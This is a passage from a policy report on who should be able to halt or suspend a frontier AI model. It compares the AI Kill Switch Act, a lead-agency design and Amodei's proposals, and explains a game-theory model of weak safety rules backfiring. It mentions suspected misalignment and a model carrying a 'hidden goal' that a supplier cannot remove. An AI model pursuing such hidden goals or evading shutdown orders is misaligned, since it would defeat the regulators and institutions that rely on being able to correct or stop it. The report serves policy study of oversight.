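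Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is far too little. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the commitment barely slows the car. Anthropic can also still sell the new model to hospitals during those 14 days.

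David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. In September, he had made the related argument that companies that want to slow down do not need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

Sacks is right that a company can act alone. Anthropic can delay its own training, and the developer in the example can stop serving its own model. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a law would apply to both. His charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because audits and waiting periods burden a rich, established company less than a new competitor, and a company that helps write the rules can favour tests it already passes. High thresholds would exempt most start-ups, though perhaps not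 those closest to catching up with the established companies.

The media scholar Dave Karpf has a similar suspicion, but he sees the danger of self-interest as a reason to regulate the companies from outside rather than leave them alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. If Congress adopted any of Amodei's ideas, it could reduce the danger of capture by having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

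Developers and the White House also disagree about how far federal law should override state law. Anthropic argued in June that a federal law should override state laws only on the safety functions that the federal law itself covers, whereas the White House's March framework would bar states from regulating AI development at all. Under the White House's approach, states could lose their power over developers before any federal authority gained similar power.

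### Keeping sector regulators and adding a lead agency

Congress or Parliament could give someone responsibility for the underlying model while still leaving hospitals to the medical regulator and banks to their supervisor. There are at least three ways to do this, each with a rough precedent in existing law.

One option is a lead agency that would take evidence from sector regulators, examine the model and give orders to the developer. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI products. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs this for its own work. However, the Commission does not have to agree, and these national authorities are not always the ones that oversee hospitals or banks.

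The United States could build on its existing system, in which each critical-infrastructure sector has a federal department responsible for it: Health and Human Services for hospitals, the Treasury for banks, the Transportation Department together with Homeland Security for transport, and Homeland Security for communications. An amendment to the AI Kill Switch Act could require the Secretary to consult these departments before issuing an order, or within a day or two after issuing an urgent one. The departments could then warn hospitals and banks through the contacts they use for cyberattacks. This fairly small change would address one of the bill's biggest omissions.

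Legislators could also require several regulators to decide together. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if two thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, agree. A similar vote would make it harder for one agency to halt a model for political reasons, but joint decisions can be very slow. Congress created the council in 2010, and the council designated its first such companies in 2013. Regulators that suspected that a model was misaligned could not wait that long, so a joint body would need a faster procedure for temporary orders.

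The least ambitious design is a duty to respond. If one regulator suspended a model, the others would have to do the same or publicly explain their refusal within a fixed time. The same council has a similar power. When it recommends stricter rules for a financial activity, the responsible regulator must adopt them or explain its refusal within 90 days. A deadline of a few days would make more sense for a suspect AI model. The duty would stop regulators from ignoring one another's evidence, but it would not let them halt the model, and each could still act only under its own law.

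A lead agency is the best of the three for suspected misalignment, because the evidence and the technical staff would be in one place and the developer would answer to one authority. But its mistakes would do more harm. A medical regulator that wrongly suspends the model harms hospitals, while a lead agency that does so leaves hospitals, banks, hauliers and phone companies all needing a fallback at once. As the calculation of displaced risk showed, this can make a halt worse than doing nothing, which is a reason to give sector regulators a formal say in how quickly an order takes effect.

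### A model of how weak rules could backfire

Most of the debate is about who should be able to stop a model. A separate question is whether rules for products alone could make the underlying model less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this could happen.

Their game has one developer and one integrator, which they call the generalist and the domain specialist. The developer moves first and raises the technology's safety from zero to β₀. The integrator then raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product. A safer product earns more, and the two companies share the revenue. Their payoffs are:

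Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Integrator: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Costs are quadratic, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the integrator or both, and the companies know the rules before they start.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The equations then give these results:

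| Minimum safety required | Developer's safety work | Safety of the product | Developer's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the integrator | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rules, the developer does some safety work because a safer product earns it more money. Once a rule requires the integrator to reach a safety level of 0.4, the developer can do nothing and leave the integrator to pay for all the safety work. The integrator still makes a small profit, so it stays in business, but it does only what the rule requires. The product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

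When rules apply to both companies, the product is twice as safe as with no rules and both companies earn more. Each wanted the other to do more safety work from the start, but neither could rely on a promise without rules to make it binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, a less cynical explanation than Sacks's.

They prove that in this simple game, whenever the companies share the revenue, some weak rule for the integrator alone makes the product less safe. The range of such rules is wider when the developer takes a larger share. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose both safety and performance, and found the same effect. In another example with one developer and three integrators, a rule for the integrators made the products less safe in two of the three fields.

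The paper finds that a rule for the integrator backfires only if it requires less safety than the companies would have provided anyway. A strict rule cannot have this effect, so the paper does not show that the FDA's controls on high-risk devices make models less safe. The finding is more relevant to weak minimum standards for products, especially if the law also exempts the developer from duties of its own.

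The game also relies on simplifying assumptions. It treats safety as one number that everyone can measure, assumes that companies always obey the rules, and has no rival developers. The most important assumption for the four-sector example is that the integrator can make up for any safety work the developer skips. A hospital's supplier can add a check for missing allergies, but it probably cannot remove a hidden goal from the model. In that case, a regulator could not make the product safe by putting more duties on the supplier, and would need to deal with the developer for that reason alone. The paper has no data from real companies, so it shows that backfiring is possible, but not how often it happens.

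### The designs compared

The table compares the proposals on five practical questions. The lead agency in the last row is the version described above, which gives sector regulators a formal role.

| Design | Who decides? | On what evidence? | Who warns hospitals and banks? | Who runs the fallbacks? | Who permits a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | Each regulator, for its own sector | Danger or breach in a regulated product, firm or service | The regulator or the supplier, within that sector | Deployers | The regulator that acted |
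| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | The developer, after the order | Deployers, perhaps with a backup from the developer | Not stated |
| FINRA-like body | An expert board under federal oversight | Tests, mainly before release | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Amodei's proposals | The government | Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
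| Lead agency | The agency, after consulting sector regulators | Reports from every sector, plus its own tests | Sector regulators | Deployers, under sector rules | The agency for the model, and sector regulators for products |

The proposals differ most on what evidence an order requires. The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident, which protects developers from speculative orders but leaves a suspect model running. A body that relied on tests could act earlier, though it would sometimes halt a harmless model. The law could require less evidence for short or limited orders. A credible suspicion might justify suspending the most dangerous uses for a week or two, while a full halt would require more evidence. Similarly, the FDA can order a compulsory recall first and hold the hearing afterwards.

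Warnings and fallbacks have received much less attention. The bill's duty to notify users begins only after the order, when the model may already be unavailable. A sector regulator could warn hospitals confidentially in advance if the lead agency told it in time. Whoever gives the order, hospital staff will have to read the notes and banks will have to screen payments without the model. Only the sector regulators can readily make hospitals and banks practise this, because they already inspect them.

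A restart would involve at least two decisions. The lead agency would have to decide whether the developer had fixed the model. If the problem was a hidden goal, the agency might have to accept a replacement model instead. The hospital and the bank might then have to validate their products again under their own rules. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can ask the Secretary to reconsider an order only in the order's first 48 hours. A developer that fixed its model three months later would have no set procedure for getting the order lifted, and its customers would not know what the government required before lifting it.
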